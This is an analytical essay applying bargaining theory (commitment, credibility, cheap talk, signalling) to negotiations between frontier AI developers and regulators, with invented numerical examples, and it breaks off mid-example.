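# Commitment and credibility in negotiations between AI developers and regulators

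## Who negotiates with whom, and what is a commitment?

Companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models bargain with governments over the rules for building and selling them. Some of this bargaining is direct negotiation over a contract or the text of a code of conduct, but most of it takes place in public. A company may pledge to test its models, denounce a bill, or hint that it might leave a market. Officials make threats and promises too, and each side must decide whether to believe the other. Economists and strategists developed a theory of such moves in the second half of the twentieth century, with wage talks, nuclear deterrence and monetary policy in mind. Its central, counterintuitive finding is that a party can gain by giving up some of its choices.

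### The parties

One side consists of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best known. Definitions of the group differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts any general-purpose system that performs no more than a year behind the best. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would instead cover developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A company near the threshold has reason to dispute the definition before negotiating anything else.

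The other side is harder to identify, because "the government" is several parties that have different powers and disagree with each other. In December 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, sought comment on a statement that federal rules override such laws where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws. Whoever is right, a developer's agreement with the White House is not also an agreement with California or New York.

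| Party | What it wants | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Market access; light rules, or at least uniform ones; contracts | Products, investment, technical knowledge, cooperation with tests |
| Legislature | Safety, information about risks, credit with voters | A favourable statute, or relief from other laws |
| Regulatory agency | Information and compliance | Approval, guidance, leniency |
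| President or governor | Investment, safety, political credit | A signature, a veto, orders to agencies |
| The state as customer | Capable models, on its own terms of use | Contracts |

These wants conflict within a single office. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes a president who sees the industry as an engine of the stock market, and a poll in which 64% of Americans think AI has developed too fast. The leading proposals in Congress are as much about information as about safety. They would require developers to report incidents and submit to continuous independent evaluation.

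Developers put great weight on uniformity. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told a panel in December 2026 that the industry wants one national standard and that "preemption for its own sake", meaning a federal law that overrides state laws, is not the objective. The industry's response to a strict national standard would test that claim, but so far there is no national standard, strict or lenient. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft that proposed to override state laws for three years, but by November one of the draft's two sponsors wanted any state law more protective than the federal one to survive.

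How much a developer can achieve by withholding its products depends on its alternatives. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model these choices as a three-step game in *AI regulation*. A government first decides whether to regulate. The company then complies, withdraws, or evades the rule by moving the regulated activity to a laxer country while still serving customers in the first. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad. Evasion is easier for digital services than for cars because digital services don't have to pass through a port. For example, Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law gave it a defence, and offered the resulting service to readers in Europe. Companies may also give the laxer country a share of the gains from moving, so that it has a reason to stay lax. Companies withdraw when compliance and evasion are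 both too burdensome. Anyone assessing a threat to leave should therefore first check whether the company can easily evade the rule, since a company that can has little reason to leave.

### The vocabulary of bargaining

A party's *outside option* is what it gets if it walks away. For a developer that objects to one state's law, this is the profit it would still earn everywhere else. There is usually a range of terms that both sides would prefer to their outside options, and they bargain over where in that range to settle. *Leverage* is the ability to move the agreed terms in one's own favour. A defence ministry that can buy similar models from three rival developers has more leverage than one with a single supplier.

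A *commitment* is a step that makes it impossible for a party to avoid a later action, or leaves the party worse off if it does. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, described its essence as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". A developer commits itself to testing when it signs a contract under which it forfeits money if it releases an untested model, but not when it merely announces that it intends to test. A declaration is *credible* when the other side believes it because the speaker would have reason to carry it out when the time came. For example, an agency's threat of a fine is credible if the statute fixes the amount and the agency loses nothing by collecting it.

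*Cheap talk* is a statement that binds nobody and requires no sacrifice from the speaker. In the autumn of 2026 many AI executives said that governments could play a crucial role in supervising the technology, and AP observed that nobody could tell how much oversight their companies would accept. These statements may be sincere, but an executive who wanted no oversight could make them just as easily.

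### Threats and promises

The threat "we will leave if you pass this" and the promise "we will test before release" are both statements about future conduct that aim to change what a government does now. Schelling distinguished threats from promises by when they burden the speaker. A threat does so when it fails, because a successful threat never has to be carried out, while a promise does so when it succeeds, because it succeeds only if the speaker keeps it.

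If a developer threatens to quit a whole continent over one reporting rule and the rule is dropped, it never has to carry out the threat. Exaggerating therefore adds no burden, and the only limit is that regulators must still believe the threat. But a developer that promises twelve weeks of testing when six would have satisfied everyone has to complete all twelve.

Some statements that sound like threats are forecasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer makes a profit of 100 a year in a state and that a proposed rule would cost it 120 a year to follow. The developer would leave if the rule passed, and saying so only informs legislators of its incentives. If the rule would cost 30 instead, the developer would still earn 70 by staying and nothing by leaving. Its threat to leave is then credible only if it has some other reason to follow through, such as a reputation that staying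 would damage. Legislators seldom know whether the true cost is 30 or 120, so developers' statements about cost deserve close scrutiny. If the rule passes despite the threat, leaving can no longer prevent it, but staying would still embarrass the developer, so both sides start looking for an interpretation of the original statement that allows the developer to stay.

The power to make promises depends on being open to punishment for breaking them. Schelling noticed that textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. It is a privilege because a company that nobody can sue cannot borrow or sign a contract, since nobody could enforce its promises. Similarly, a law that held developers to their own safety frameworks (their published policies on which model capabilities call for which safeguards) would burden them but also help them, because officials could then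 rely on what the frameworks say. Tam notes in *United States*, which surveys the state laws, that California has required large developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026.

### Why a good plan goes bad

A promise made in good faith and with foresight can still fail. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that the plan that is best when it is announced may no longer be best when it is time to carry it out. Economists call this *time inconsistency*.

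Their clearest example is a flood plain. A government doesn't want anyone to build there, and says it won't pay for dams or levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses are there, it will make sense for the government to protect them. So they build, and the government sends army engineers to build levees, which is a reasonable decision by that point.

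The algebra locates the fault. In a two-period version, policymakers choose π₁ and then π₂, private parties choose x₁ and then x₂, and a function S of all four measures how well society does. Private parties look ahead, so x₁ (the houses) depends on the π₂ they expect (the levees). A policymaker who reaches the second period takes x₁ as settled and chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

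Seen from the start, the best plan has one more term on the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The extra term is the effect of the expected policy on choices that people made before the policy arrived. By the second period those choices can no longer change, so the policymaker has no incentive to consider them. The two rules agree only when the extra term is zero, either because expectations did not affect earlier choices or because those choices did not matter.

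A developer's promise to test has the same structure. Suppose, again with invented figures, that legislators will shelve a bill if they believe the developer will test its next model for six weeks. The developer gains 50 from escaping the bill and loses 20 from the delay, so on the day of the announcement the plan is worth 30. The legislators shelve the bill. Months later the model is ready and a rival is about to release its own. The developer already has the 50. It would lose 20 by testing and perhaps 5, in embarrassment, by skipping the tests, so it skips them.

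Legislators who can work this out in advance will pass the bill, and the developer will lose the 30 it might have had. A penalty of 25 for skipping the tests would save the bargain. When the time came, testing would be cheaper for the developer than skipping the tests, everyone could see this, and the developer would never pay the penalty. The legislators' ability to revive the bill might have the same effect, provided they could find out about the breach and reviving the bill were not too much trouble.

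Governments have the problem too. Suppose an agency announces that it will order any untested model off the market. A developer releases one anyway, and hospitals and software firms come to depend on it. The order would then hurt the people it was meant to protect, and the developer, like the builder on the flood plain, may have counted on this. Governments' promises are no more reliable than their threats. Kydland and Prescott point out that once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to deny it a patent, though no inventor would have bothered on those terms. A state that has attracted data centres by promising light rules is similarly tempted to break that promise once they are built. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists prudential regulation, the rules that keep banks sound, among the fields where the problem is most notable.

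A change of government is a simpler threat to commitments than time inconsistency, which can arise even when the same president keeps the same aims. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) records that Executive Order 14179, issued by a new president with new aims, revoked earlier orders that had set federal AI safety requirements.

### Stances, binding steps and checks

A company can state a position publicly, or it can take a binding step that raises what it would lose by abandoning that position. AI policy has produced far more public statements than binding steps. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary pledges from 15 companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) warns that such pledges can make a company appear to take significant action when it changes nothing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds that developers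 revise their commitments unilaterally, so these commitments are only weakly binding.

A negotiator can sometimes make a commitment with words alone, because someone who declares a position publicly enough may be unable to retreat without disgrace. Schelling thought that pledging one's reputation was sometimes the only means of commitment available. But it works only if the audience can see both the original position and the final outcome. A company has no disgrace to fear if the talks are secret or if nobody can tell whether it kept its word.

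Much therefore depends on what outsiders can see. Monitoring and verification are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Monitoring* means observing what a developer does, continuously or at intervals. *Verification* means establishing whether a particular claim or promise holds, using evidence that does not rest on the developer's word. An outside body that receives a weekly log of test runs is monitoring the developer. It has verified the promise to test only when it has established that the tests took place and that the developer ran them on the model it then released.

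Monitoring can be light. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests asking whether a developer notified the authorities of a release and shared its risk assessments. Verification requires more evidence. For treaties between states, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) requires evidence that a party's declared activities comply with the rules and that it has no undeclared ones. Brundage and colleagues warn that a verification finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

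Some promises, such as a developer's promise to "take safety seriously", cannot be verified as worded. Schelling proposed restating such promises in terms of something observable, even if it is not what anyone really wants. For example, a politician who bribes a voter cannot check a secret ballot, so he pays only if he wins the election. Similarly, a developer might promise to publish its test results 30 days before release. Officials could check whether it did so, but they would still have to judge whether the tests were any good.

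The record from which one can judge all this is short, and most of it lies in these episodes:

- May 2023: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says that the company might leave the European Union over its draft AI law.
- July 2023: The White House announces the first voluntary safety pledges by AI companies.
- May 2024: Developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- July 2025: The European Union publishes a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Meta declines to sign it.
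- July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- Early 2026: Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms for the use of its models.
- July 2026: Two members of the House introduce the FRONTIER Act, which would limit what states may require of developers.
- September 2026: Six technology chief executives sign a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external auditors, in the same month as pledges to let outside evaluators work inside the companies.

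## When does tying your own hands win a better deal?

Two parties who would both gain from any of several agreements have no obvious place to stop haggling. Each knows the other could accept a little less. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that a party in this position concedes when it believes the other side won't. A bargainer can therefore gain by becoming unable to concede, provided the other side knows it.

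His example is a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer wants to pay $16,000, which the seller would accept if she had to. If he merely says that he won't go higher, she has no reason to believe him, since he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. If the seller understands this, she sells for $16,000 and the buyer never pays the forfeit.

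The bet works only if the seller can see it. Likewise, a board resolution that forbids a company's negotiators to accept some clause is no use if the regulator can't see it. The bet must also be hard to undo, and Schelling pointed out that many contracts are not. The seller could go to the person who took the bet, threaten to sell for $16,000 (in which case that person collects nothing), and offer him a small sum to release the buyer. If the buyer had bet with many people, the seller might find it too expensive to deal with them all. By the same reasoning, a developer that has promised one investor never to hand over its model is easier to release than one that has written the promise into contracts with thousands of customers.

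Timing matters too, because the other side may also be able to bind itself. Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final, so whoever speaks first wins. But if the two sides bargain by post, their letters may cross, binding each to a price the other cannot accept. If a legislature has already made outside testing a condition of sale, a developer that then swears never to submit to it gains nothing and may be unable to sell its product.

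### How much is a cost of backing down worth?

Most commitments are less strict than the bet. A party can usually back down, but it incurs a penalty that grows the further it retreats. Muthoo (1996) studied this case in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*. Two sides, here a firm and a regulator, divide the gains from an agreement. They simultaneously declare the share each wants. If the declared shares add up to more than the total gains, the two sides bargain, and each incurs a penalty for every unit by which it falls short of what it declared. The penalty per unit is kF for the firm and kR for the regulator.

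Muthoo assumed that haggling leads to the *Nash bargaining solution*, the split that makes the product of the two sides' payoffs as large as possible. The assumption has some basis, since two equally patient parties who exchange offers in quick succession end up close to that split, as Dutta (2012) notes in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*.

When the penalties are proportional to the retreat, one can solve the model by hand. Let the whole be 1. The firm has declared zF and the regulator zR, and they settle on a share x for the firm. Their payoffs are

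uF = x − kF(zF − x)

uR = (1 − x) − kR(zR − (1 − x)).

If x rises by one small unit, the firm gains 1 + kF, which is the unit itself plus the penalty it no longer pays. The regulator loses 1 + kR for the same reason. The product of the payoffs is at its largest when these two effects balance:

(1 + kF)uR = (1 + kR)uF.

It remains to find what each side will declare. Suppose the two declarations add up to exactly 1, so that neither side has to retreat and the payoffs are simply x and 1 − x. If (1 + kF)(1 − x) is greater than (1 + kR)x, the firm can declare slightly more and get it, because haggling will then make the regulator do the retreating. If it is smaller, the regulator can do the same to the firm. Neither side has a reason to ask for more only when the two expressions are equal:

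(1 + kF)(1 − x) = (1 + kR)x

x = (1 + kF) / (2 + kF + kR).

| Firm's penalty kF | Regulator's penalty kR | Calculation | Firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 3 | 3 | 4/8 | 50% |

With no penalties, the declarations don't commit either side, and the two split the gains evenly. When only the firm faces a penalty of 3 for each unit it retreats from its declaration, it loses 4 per unit of retreat while the regulator loses 1, so the firm gets four times the regulator's share. It declares 80% and gets 80%, so it incurs no penalty. When the regulator faces the same penalty, both sides lose 4 per unit of retreat and again split the gains evenly.

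The penalty discourages a firm with such an advantage from declaring 90% or 100%. If the firm declared 81%, it would get 80.375% after haggling, and its penalty would be three times the 0.625-point shortfall, or 1.875 points. It would end up with the equivalent of 78.5%, which is worse than if it had declared 80%. Tying one's hands also has diminishing returns. Against an uncommitted regulator, raising the firm's penalty from 0 to 3 times the shortfall wins it 30 percentage points, but raising it from 3 to 9 times wins only another 11.

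These exact figures depend on how the haggling works. Dutta replaced the haggling with a single last choice, in which each side either sticks to its declaration or accepts the other's offer, and both get nothing if both stick. This makes a range of splits possible instead of just one. With penalties of 3 and 0, the firm gets between 75% and 100%, and with 3 and 3, it gets between 43% and 57%. Commitment still helps whichever side has more of it.

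Dutta's version also shows how an extreme demand can backfire. Suppose there is 100 to divide, the regulator has publicly demanded 50, and it loses 1 for each unit of retreat. If the firm demands 90, the regulator would have to retreat by 40 to accept the remaining 10. That would leave it at minus 30, so it prefers no deal. If the firm demands 60, the regulator retreats by only 10 and keeps 30 after the penalty, so it concedes. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) makes the same point in a model of a longer negotiation, where the more a party asks for, the more firmly it commits its opponent. A developer that rejects every form of oversight leaves officials with nothing to show voters, and may find them harder to move than if it had objected to one clause.

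People who can commit seem to demand less than these models imply. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of strangers divided €12. One player proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer kept €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first bind herself, visibly and irrevocably, to reject anything below an amount she chose. A responder who cared only about money would have demanded €10, since the proposer would get €2 either way, but most demanded about half. In the later rounds of this version, pairs lost almost no money to rejected offers, while pairs without the power to commit kept losing money that way.

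Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the restraint. I would not count on either in a dispute between a company and an agency, where the negotiators answer to other people and the stakes are higher than the experiment's €12. But the experiment suggests that a party with the power to commit may use it to secure a fair split, and that the other side may readily accept this.

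### Deadlock

In Muthoo's model everyone knows the penalties in advance, so neither side declares a position that it will later have to abandon. In practice, a chief executive who draws a line in public doesn't know how many people will care if she later crosses it. Vincent Crawford modelled this uncertainty in 1982, and *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) restates his model in simplified form. Each side makes its demand before it learns its own penalty for backing down, and it never learns the other side's. Both may then demand too much, each hoping that it will be stuck with its demand while the other is free to give way. If both are stuck, there is no deal. In Dutta's version, if the chance of getting stuck is less than one half, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side would gain by departing alone) carries some risk of deadlock. Weak commitments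 don't remove this risk because the less likely both sides are to get stuck, the more tempting it is for each to demand too much.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) made the same point with a simpler model in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*. Trying to commit slightly lowers a side's payoff and succeeds with a fixed probability q. If q is less than one, both sides try, and the talks fail with probability q².

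Suppose a developer and a regulator have 100 to divide. Each can commit to demanding 80, and each commitment holds with probability one half. If neither commitment holds, the two sides split the 100 evenly. If both hold, the talks collapse and both sides get nothing. Each cell below gives the developer's expected payoff, then the regulator's.

| | Regulator doesn't commit | Regulator commits |
|---|---|---|
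| **Developer doesn't commit** | 50, 50 | 35, 65 |
| **Developer commits** | 65, 35 | 37.5, 37.5 |

If only the developer commits, it gets 80 half the time and 50 the other half, an average of 65, compared with 50 if neither side commits. If only the regulator commits, the developer gets 20 half the time and 50 the other half, an average of 35. If both commit, the developer is equally likely to get 80, 50, 20 or 0, an average of 37.5. The developer therefore does better by committing whatever the regulator does, and the same is true of the regulator. So both commit, a quarter of their negotiations collapse, and each expects 37.5 instead of the 50 it would get if neither committed.

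Whether both sides commit depends on how much they demand. If each could commit only to demanding 70, a developer that held back against a committed regulator would expect 40, compared with 37.5 if it committed too. At most one of them would therefore commit. The race to commit starts when the demands are so large that giving way is hardly better than risking a collapse. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, both sides demand everything, because a larger demand is no less likely to hold than a smaller one.

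Dutta objects to this assumption. If a party decides whether to give way based on what it would have to accept, a larger demand makes the other side more likely to hold firm. This gives both sides a reason to ask for less. Deadlock disappears when the loss from giving way can take any value over a wide range, turns out to be the same for both sides, and becomes almost exactly known to both before they decide whether to give way.

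His example of costs that become public is the campaign by Anna Hazare, an Indian activist, for an anti-corruption bill. When Hazare and the government took incompatible positions, nobody knew which side the public would take. The public sided with Hazare, and the rallies and opinion polls showed everyone that he would lose a great deal of credibility by retreating and that the government would lose less. The government backed down. The same might happen after a developer's public quarrel with an agency, once both can read the polls.

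Deadlock is harder to avoid when more parties have to agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models negotiations in which each of several players declares the minimum it will accept. If the decision has to be unanimous, there is always an equilibrium in which the players waste some of the gains from a deal. An equilibrium without waste exists only if there are few enough players and their declarations are likely enough to bind. An American AI bill needs the approval of the House, the Senate and usually the president, and each can announce what it will not accept before any talks with developers.

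### A reputation for stubbornness

A party that has made no commitment can still gain if others suspect it will never give in. Suppose a few obstinate developers demand 80 and would refuse anything less, even if refusing ruined them. A flexible developer can make the same demand, and officials cannot tell at first which kind they face. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul analysed this kind of bargaining in 2000. In Dutta's summary, rational bargainers imitate the obstinate ones to get a larger share, which may delay agreement.

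Flexible developers give in now and then, just often enough that officials think it worth waiting a little longer. If they all gave in on the first day, officials would take any developer still holding out on the second to be obstinate and would concede to it, so a flexible developer would do better to wait a day. If they all held out forever, officials would gain nothing by waiting and would concede at once.

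Suppose officials would get 20 by conceding today and 50 if the developer gave in, and they lose 1 for each month of delay. They would gain 30 if the developer gave in, so waiting another month is worthwhile if there is a one in thirty chance of that happening during the month. Suppose they also start out believing that one developer in ten is obstinate. Each month that the developer holds out, officials think it slightly more likely that the developer is obstinate. They put the chance at 15% after a year and about 23% after two. Meanwhile, the gains from agreement shrink for both sides.

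If a deadline meant the officials lost 5 for each month of delay, they would need a one in six chance each month that the developer would concede to make waiting worthwhile. If the developer still held out for a year, the officials would put the probability that it was obstinate at 89%. Other things equal, the side that loses more from delay is the one that concedes.

Commitments that wear off lead to a similar contest. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), two sides commit to incompatible offers and agree once one commitment has decayed. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the terms. Public anger at a technology company tends to fade, so a party that relies on it may have less time than it thinks.

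A reputation is worth more to a party with other negotiations ahead of it. Schelling observed that a union that deals with many plants can stake its reputation on one wage demand, while an employer who deals only with that union cannot. A large developer is in the union's position when it tells one American state that any concession made there would have to be repeated in other states. Officials who supervise several developers can use the same argument, since leniency to one would bring requests from the rest.

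### What makes it expensive to back down?

The penalty k is a given number in the models, but in Schelling's examples it comes from people who would be angry or from rules that are hard to change. Union leaders stir up their members before a wage negotiation to show management that they would lose their jobs if they accepted less than they demanded. Reducing their own authority in this way strengthens their bargaining position.

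A developer's staff can play the same role as the union's members. If a chief executive promises employees that their work will never go into some product, the company will attract people who care about the promise, and some of them will leave if the company breaks it. If a concession worth 10 to the company would drive out engineers who would cost 30 to replace, the company faces a penalty of 3 per unit, as in the example above. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in early 2026 is the obvious case to test for this effect.

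A developer loses more by backing down if customers chose it for its position, and more still if the position is in their contracts. A charter can instead take the decision away from the negotiators. Schelling gives the example of an agent whose board has authorised him to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. A developer whose charter required a shareholder vote to change a safety policy could make a similar claim, but it would stop being convincing once officials noticed how quickly the developer could call the vote.

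Investors can strengthen or weaken a company's commitment to its position. Those who bought shares because of its principles will punish the company for backing down, but those who want revenue will punish it for holding out, and a regulator who knows that these investors are growing impatient has less reason to concede. Staff whose wealth is in the company's shares may weaken its commitment in the same way.

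What a party commits to also matters. Schelling doubted that a union could be really firm about $2.07½ an hour, because nobody would see why $2.02¼ was out of the question. A principle is easier to defend. A developer could hardly persuade anyone that it can accept 30 days of testing but not 31, but it might be believed if it said that no outsider will ever hold a copy of its model. The wording must still leave little room for reinterpretation. A company that has promised only to be "responsible" can accept almost any terms and say that it has kept its word, and officials know this.

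A statute is usually the strongest way for a government to tie its own hands. Schelling noted that American negotiators who are free to make the best deal they can may end up giving way, because their partners expect them to. If Congress has fixed the American position in law and will not meet again in time to change it, the negotiators cannot concede. Similarly, an official whose statute requires outside testing can discuss who does the testing and when, but she can truthfully say she has no power to waive it.

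The effect of a deadline depends on what happens when it passes. The developer has to reach a deal in time if a strict rule will otherwise take effect automatically, but it only has to prolong the talks if the bill will die at the end of the session. But legislators can also use the end of a session to pressure a president. In Schelling's example, they attach a rider, or extra provision, to a bill at the last moment, so the president has to sign the whole bill or lose it.

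Voters tie a government's hands when they know what it promised and would notice if it gave way. The public unease in the poll that AP reported gives politicians an audience for a tough line, but that unease isn't tied to any particular clause, and an official could drop most clauses without the public noticing. To bind itself through its voters, a government has to tell them in advance exactly what it will insist on, and it then risks being unable to accept a reasonable offer.

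Governments can also make a threat easier to carry out by breaking it into smaller threats. Schelling thought that a donor's threat to cut off all foreign aid was hard to believe because it would hurt both sides so badly, while a small cut for each small misuse of funds was believable, and recipients would soon learn from it. An order to withdraw a widely used model has the same weakness as the threat to end all aid. A fine that grows each week would be easier to impose, and a developer would have more reason to expect it.

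Once a party has decided to give way, its opponent should make conceding as easy as possible. Schelling advised helping the other side show that a concession is consistent with what it said before, and not treating it as a surrender. If a developer is about to accept outside testing, for example, the regulator might let it announce the testing as an extension of its own policy. Boasting of a victory would make it harder for the developer to concede.

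### When commitment doesn't help

Commitment can move the terms only within the range that both sides prefer to no deal. Suppose a regulator could get 30 out of 100 by passing a law that needs no cooperation from the developer. If the developer commits itself to demanding 80, the regulator is left with 20, so it passes the law. A larger penalty for retreating would not change the regulator's choice, and would ensure that the developer does not lower its demand in time to reach a deal.

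Outside options weaken a reputation for stubbornness for the same reason. Dutta reports a 2002 result by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel that outside options may cancel the effect of obstinate types. An official with a good alternative leaves if she thinks the developer is obstinate, instead of waiting to find out whether it really is. A flexible developer that pretends to be obstinate therefore loses the deal it hoped to improve.

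A further advantage for governments is that they often write the rules under which they bargain. The theory behind Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment shows how much these rules matter. If both players care only about money, the proposer takes the whole €12 when the responder cannot commit. If the responder can commit and nothing else changes, she gets €10.

A legislature can act before a developer commits itself, so that the commitment comes too late to deter it. Officials can insist on private talks, so that the developer has no audience to stake its reputation on. They can also bring in other issues. Schelling described a negotiation over cheese and car tariffs in which one side threatens to raise an unrelated tariff purely as a punishment. A government that is both regulator and customer could likewise use a contract as a threat in a dispute over safety rules. The developer can try to keep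 the two negotiations separate, but this is difficult when the government controls both.

A law can even reduce a firm's penalty for backing down. Employees who would resign if their firm volunteered to share its models with the state may stay if a law requires it, because the firm can say it had no choice. In the Muthoo example, if such a law cut the firm's penalty from 3 to 1 and the regulator still had none, the firm's share would fall from 80% to 67%.

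Not every government can change the rules. A state agency cannot rewrite a federal statute, and a president without a majority in Congress may be unable to change the law at all. If a government that can change the rules does so whenever it is losing, developers will put little faith in its promises of light regulation.

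## When should a regulator believe what a developer says?

Officials who write rules for AI get much of their information from the companies they regulate. A developer knows better than any official how its model behaves, what a safeguard would cost, and whether it intends to keep a promise. But it also gains if officials think well of it, so they can't simply take its word, though they would lose a lot of information if they ignored it.

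### What words alone can convey

Cheap talk can be informative even when the speaker has a reason to distort the truth. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender whose message influences a receiver's decision, which affects them both. In the model, the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies. These ranges can be narrower when the two parties' interests are closer.

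In an AI version of the standard example, θ is the amount of freedom that a new model can safely have, on a scale from 0 (keeping it in the laboratory) to 1 (selling it without restrictions). The developer knows θ, but the regulator thinks every value is equally likely. The regulator wants to grant exactly θ, while the developer wants θ + b, where b is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the freedom the regulator grants and the freedom that side wants.

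Suppose b, the extra freedom a developer wants beyond what its model merits, is 0.05, and the regulator believes whatever number the developer reports. A developer whose model merits 0.50 would report 0.55 and get exactly what it wanted. Once the regulator learned to subtract 0.05, the developer would add 0.10, and the numbers would soon mean nothing. Broad grades can remain credible, because a developer that claimed the next grade up would often get more freedom than it wants.

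To find the grades, consider a developer whose model lies exactly on the border between two of them. It must be indifferent between the two, and the regulator responds to each grade by granting its midpoint. The freedom this developer wants must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. If t₀, t₁ and t₂ are successive borders,

t₁ + b = ½ [(t₀ + t₁)/2 + (t₁ + t₂)/2]

t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b.

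Each grade is wider than the one below it by 4b. With a bias of 1/20 the difference is 0.2, which allows three grades with widths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. A fourth would not fit, because even if the lowest grade had no width, the other three would need 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. With a bias of 1/4 the difference is 1, so even a second grade would not fit and the developer conveys nothing. In general, j grades are possible only if b is less than 1/(2j(j − 1)), a condition Jain and Roy (2026) derive in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*. Their formula for the receiver's error gives the last column below.

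| Developer's bias | Most grades possible | Reduction in the regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 5 | 92% |
| 1/20 | 3 | 81% |
| 1/10 | 2 | 63% |
| 1/5 | 2 | 27% |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | 0% |

The regulator learns more when a developer reports a low grade than a high one, because the lower grades cover narrower ranges of θ. With a bias of 1/20, a developer that says its model needs tight control places θ within a range 0.13 wide. If it says the model is fit for wide release, the range is four times as wide.

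Vagueness hurts the developer too. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4*, a set of graduate slides on cheap talk, that with these preferences both sides are better off when messages are more informative. But there is always another equilibrium in which the sender's messages convey no information. If officials ignore everything developers say, developers have no reason to choose their words carefully, so officials are right to ignore them.

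The bias can also change with circumstances. In Jain and Roy's main example, a regional manager wants to expand her division by more than headquarters does, and the gap grows when demand is strong. Good news about demand therefore makes her less believable about local conditions, even though the two are unrelated. For the same reason, a developer's assurance that its model is ready deserves less weight when the market is booming or a rival is about to release a product.

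Officials can learn more from cheap talk by asking for comparisons. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so the buyer can believe him when he says which is better, but not when he says that both are excellent. If the value to the buyer of each good, and of buying nothing, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the seller's comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an official might learn little by asking whether a model is safe, but more by asking which of two kinds of misuse is harder to prevent, provided that strict rules on either would cost the developer about the same.

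The regulator can also question several developers that know the same facts. If she makes the decision they all like least whenever their accounts differ, each developer has a reason to be honest when it expects the others to be. Wolitzky warns that there may be no decision they all like least. The method also fails if the developers agree on a story beforehand.

A regulator does better still if she can commit to a rule before hearing from anyone. Suppose a statute lets each developer choose its own level of freedom up to a cap of 0.95. With a bias of 1/20, most developers would take 0.05 too much, but the regulator's expected loss would be 97% lower than with no information, compared with 81% under cheap talk. But she would know they had taken too much and would be tempted to reduce it. If developers expected this, they would inflate their choices, and she would be back to interpreting cheap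 talk.

### Signals that a careless firm can't afford

An action can be convincing when words are not. Michael Spence showed this in 1973 with a model of the job market, and he set out several versions of it in a later chapter, *Signaling, Screening, and Information*. In the model, employers can observe workers' education but not their productivity. If education is easier to get for more productive workers, employers can infer productivity from education, even if nobody learned anything useful at school.

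Suppose a developer can give outside evaluators access to its models and staff. Granting access costs a careful firm 2, mostly in staff time and security. It costs a careless firm 9, because the evaluators would find faults that the firm would have to fix before release. Officials regulate firms less strictly if they grant access, which is worth 5 to either firm. The careful firm gains 3 by granting access and the careless firm would lose 4, so only the careful firm does it, and officials are right to trust a firm that does. Access works as a signal because the reward lies between the two costs. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) states half of this condition in general form: the signal must cost the worse type at least as much as it would gain by passing for the better one.

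Now suppose the careless firm learns to show evaluators a prepared version of its model, and its cost of granting access falls from 9 to 4. If lighter treatment is still worth 5, the careless firm grants access too, and officials can no longer tell it from the careful one. Officials who notice this will become less generous. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and the treatment is worth 5 times the officials' confidence that a firm granting access is careful.

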